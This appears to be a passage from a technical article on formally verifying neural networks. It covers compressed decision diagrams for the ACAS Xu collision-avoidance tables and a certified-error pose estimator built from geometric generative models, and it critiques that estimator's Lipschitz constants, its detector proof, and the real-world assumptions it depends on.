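Boniol and colleagues compress the original table without using a neural network. Their binary decision diagram tests the input bits one at a time until it reaches an advisory. When two branches continue identically, the diagram stores the continuation only once. This saves a lot of space because neighbouring encounters usually have the same advisory.

ACAS Xu has one table for each of the five possible previous advisories, and each table covers about 90 million encounters and takes up 944 MB. The diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB each and give the same advisory as the table at every grid point. They are smaller partly because they leave out the scores, but even a table with one byte per advisory would need about 90 MB. On a desktop computer, a lookup took 0.45 microseconds on average with the diagram and 1.58 with the networks.

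Neither the diagram nor the networks in Christensen and colleagues' Safety Nets keep the scores needed to combine advice about several intruders. For a single intruder, there seems to be little reason to use a network instead of the diagram.

The diagrams also made it possible to check the tables themselves, which matters because a Safety Net would reproduce any mistake in its table. Four of the ten safety properties that researchers had used to test the networks fail in at least one of the five tables. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the properties should count as the correct specification.

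### Why the method does not work for images

A greyscale image of 28×28 pixels, the size of a handwritten digit in the standard test collection, has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888. Rounding every pixel to black or white still leaves about 10^236. At a billion images per second, a computer would check about 3×10^16 in a year.

Even if a computer could check them all, it would have no table of correct answers to compare the results with. The collision-avoidance networks are also fully connected, not convolutional. Their few inputs have no neighbouring pixels for a filter to slide over, so their success is not evidence about convolutional networks.

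### Generating images of a known object

A specification becomes possible again if the camera looks at a single flat object of known shape. The image then depends on the camera's pose, which consists of three numbers for position and three for orientation. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) train a network to recover the pose from the image. They choose each pose first and generate the image from it, so they always know the correct answer.

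Their generator, called a geometric generative model, describes the object as a set of polygons. It calculates where each corner appears in an image *w* pixels wide and *h* pixels high:

```
column = f · X / Z + w / 2
row    = f · Y / Z + h / 2
```

*X*, *Y* and *Z* give the corner's position relative to the camera, with *Z* as the distance ahead. The focal length in pixels, *f*, is about 533 for the camera in their experiments. A corner 10 centimetres to the right of the camera's axis appears 53 pixels from the image centre at a distance of 1 metre, and 27 pixels at 2 metres.

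The generator then decides which pixels lie inside each polygon. For every edge it calculates a number whose sign shows on which side of the edge the pixel lies. The pixel is inside if all the signs agree, which the generator tests by comparing two sums:

```
edge values     sum of absolute values     absolute value of sum
 3, 5, 2                 10                         10              inside
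-3, 5, 2                 10                          4              outside
```

Two ReLUs can calculate an absolute value, so the generator can be written as a network without any training. All its weights follow from the object's dimensions and the camera's data sheet. The generator in the verification competition was trained to produce images and might produce incorrect ones. For this generator, the only uncertainty is whether the real object and camera match the formulas.

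### The certified error

The pose estimator is a convolutional network with four convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. After training it on generated images, Santa Cruz and colleagues test it on a regular grid of poses and calculate a bound for all the poses in between:

```
error ≤ (δ + η) · (Lg · Le + 1) + ε
```

Here ε is the largest error at any grid pose, and η is the grid step, 50 millimetres in position and 5 degrees in angle. *Lg* and *Le*, the Lipschitz constants of the generator and the estimator, limit how much the estimate can change between one grid pose and the next. The greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image is δ, which the researchers set to zero because no two images on the grid were identical.

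The tests used a slow-vehicle sign about 40 centimetres across and a model of runway markings measuring 30 by 10 centimetres. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the calculated maximum error of a program that ignores the image and always reports the middle of the permitted range of poses. The calculation assumes that position errors are straight-line distances.

| | Slow-vehicle sign | Runway markings |
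|---|---|---|
| Distance from the camera | 0.35–1.5 m | 1.2–4 m |
| Largest error on the grid | 375 mm, 16.0° | 1,963 mm, 24.5° |
| Certified bound | 434 mm, 21.8° | 2,033 mm, 31.5° |
| Always reporting the middle | 816 mm, 45° | 1,637 mm, 20° |

For the runway markings, the certified error bound is looser than the one guaranteed by the program that ignores the image. The estimator's error is usually much smaller than its bound, with a median of 128 millimetres and 2.5 degrees over 10,000 random poses, but a certificate has to cover the worst case.

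The Lipschitz constants also appear to be wrong. When the camera moves by a metre, an accurate estimate must move by about a metre too, so *Lg*·*Le* should be roughly 1 or more, but the paper's value for the sign is 0.165. With that value, moving the camera back from 0.5 to 1.5 metres could change the estimate by at most 0.165 metres, so the estimate would be off by at least 0.417 metres at one end. The largest error the researchers measured was only 0.375 metres. The measured errors still count as test results, but the margin meant to extend them to untested poses needs a new derivation.

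Conventional programs can solve the same problem by matching corners in the image to corners in the drawing. One such program located the sign with a median error of 3.7 millimetres, compared with 57.3 millimetres for the network. However, the program gave a usable answer for only 83.7% of the poses, and its worst angular error was 66 degrees. The network gave an answer for every pose and was never more than 11.5 degrees off in that test.

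### Finding the object among others

To handle images that contain other objects, Santa Cruz and colleagues divide the possible poses into cells. For each cell, they combine all the images that the target can produce there into a mask. The program blacks out everything outside the mask and estimates the pose from what is left. It then compares the camera image with generated images for all poses within the error bound. If none matches, it reports that the target is absent from that cell.

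The proof that this detector never misses a visible target has a gap. It assumes a grid so fine that any two poses less than one step apart produce identical images. Repeating such small moves would then never change the image, so every pose would produce the same one. Accepting matches that differ in a few pixels could close the gap. According to the paper, however, this tolerance prevents false detections only if every image without the target differs from the target's images by more than the tolerance.

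The researchers tested the system on the runway markings using an event camera, which records changes in brightness. The camera took 1,320 frames of a cluttered scene, and its pose varied by at most 20 centimetres in each of two directions and about 11 degrees in tilt. The paper shows 12 of these frames, all with errors within the bound, and gives no failure rate for the rest.

### Which tasks meet the assumptions

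The guarantee holds only if the whole object is visible and its shape matches the drawing. Snow, tyre rubber, worn paint or a branch in front of a sign can violate this condition. The object must also look different at each permitted orientation. The slow-vehicle sign, a triangle with its corners cut off, looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees, so the researchers excluded orientations that would look identical. In use, another instrument would have to rule them out.

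The camera model leaves out lens distortion and assumes that the calibration is still correct. In a comparison with real images, the corners were up to about 3 pixels from their predicted positions. The bound can allow for a limited number of wrong pixels anywhere but, according to the paper, not for a large obstruction or an image-wide change in lighting.

Lighting is probably the hardest condition to meet outdoors. The network receives a pure black-and-white image, so another program must first separate the object from its background, and the certificate does not cover that program. In the experiments, that program combined ten frames that each collected brightness changes for a tenth of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

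The best candidates are objects painted or printed to a fixed design, such as runway and taxiway markings, helicopter pads, or markers on a charging station. Traffic signs qualify too, if the task is to locate a sign of a known type. Indoor markers under controlled light come closest to meeting all the conditions.

Runway markings meet the condition on shape, but a landing aircraft sees them from far away and almost edge-on. With the camera used in the experiments, a stripe 2 metres wide would be about one pixel wide at a distance of 1 kilometre. At that distance on a 3-degree glide path, a stripe 30 metres long would be less than one pixel high. Without a much longer lens, the system could help only in the last few hundred metres.

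Pedestrians, cyclists, animals and debris cannot meet the assumptions because they have no fixed shape to put into the generator. Other aircraft have known shapes, but they are not flat, come in many types, and can appear at any angle. Even on a runway, the certificate would cover only the location of the markings. A vehicle parked beyond them would count as clutter, and the mask would remove it from the image.
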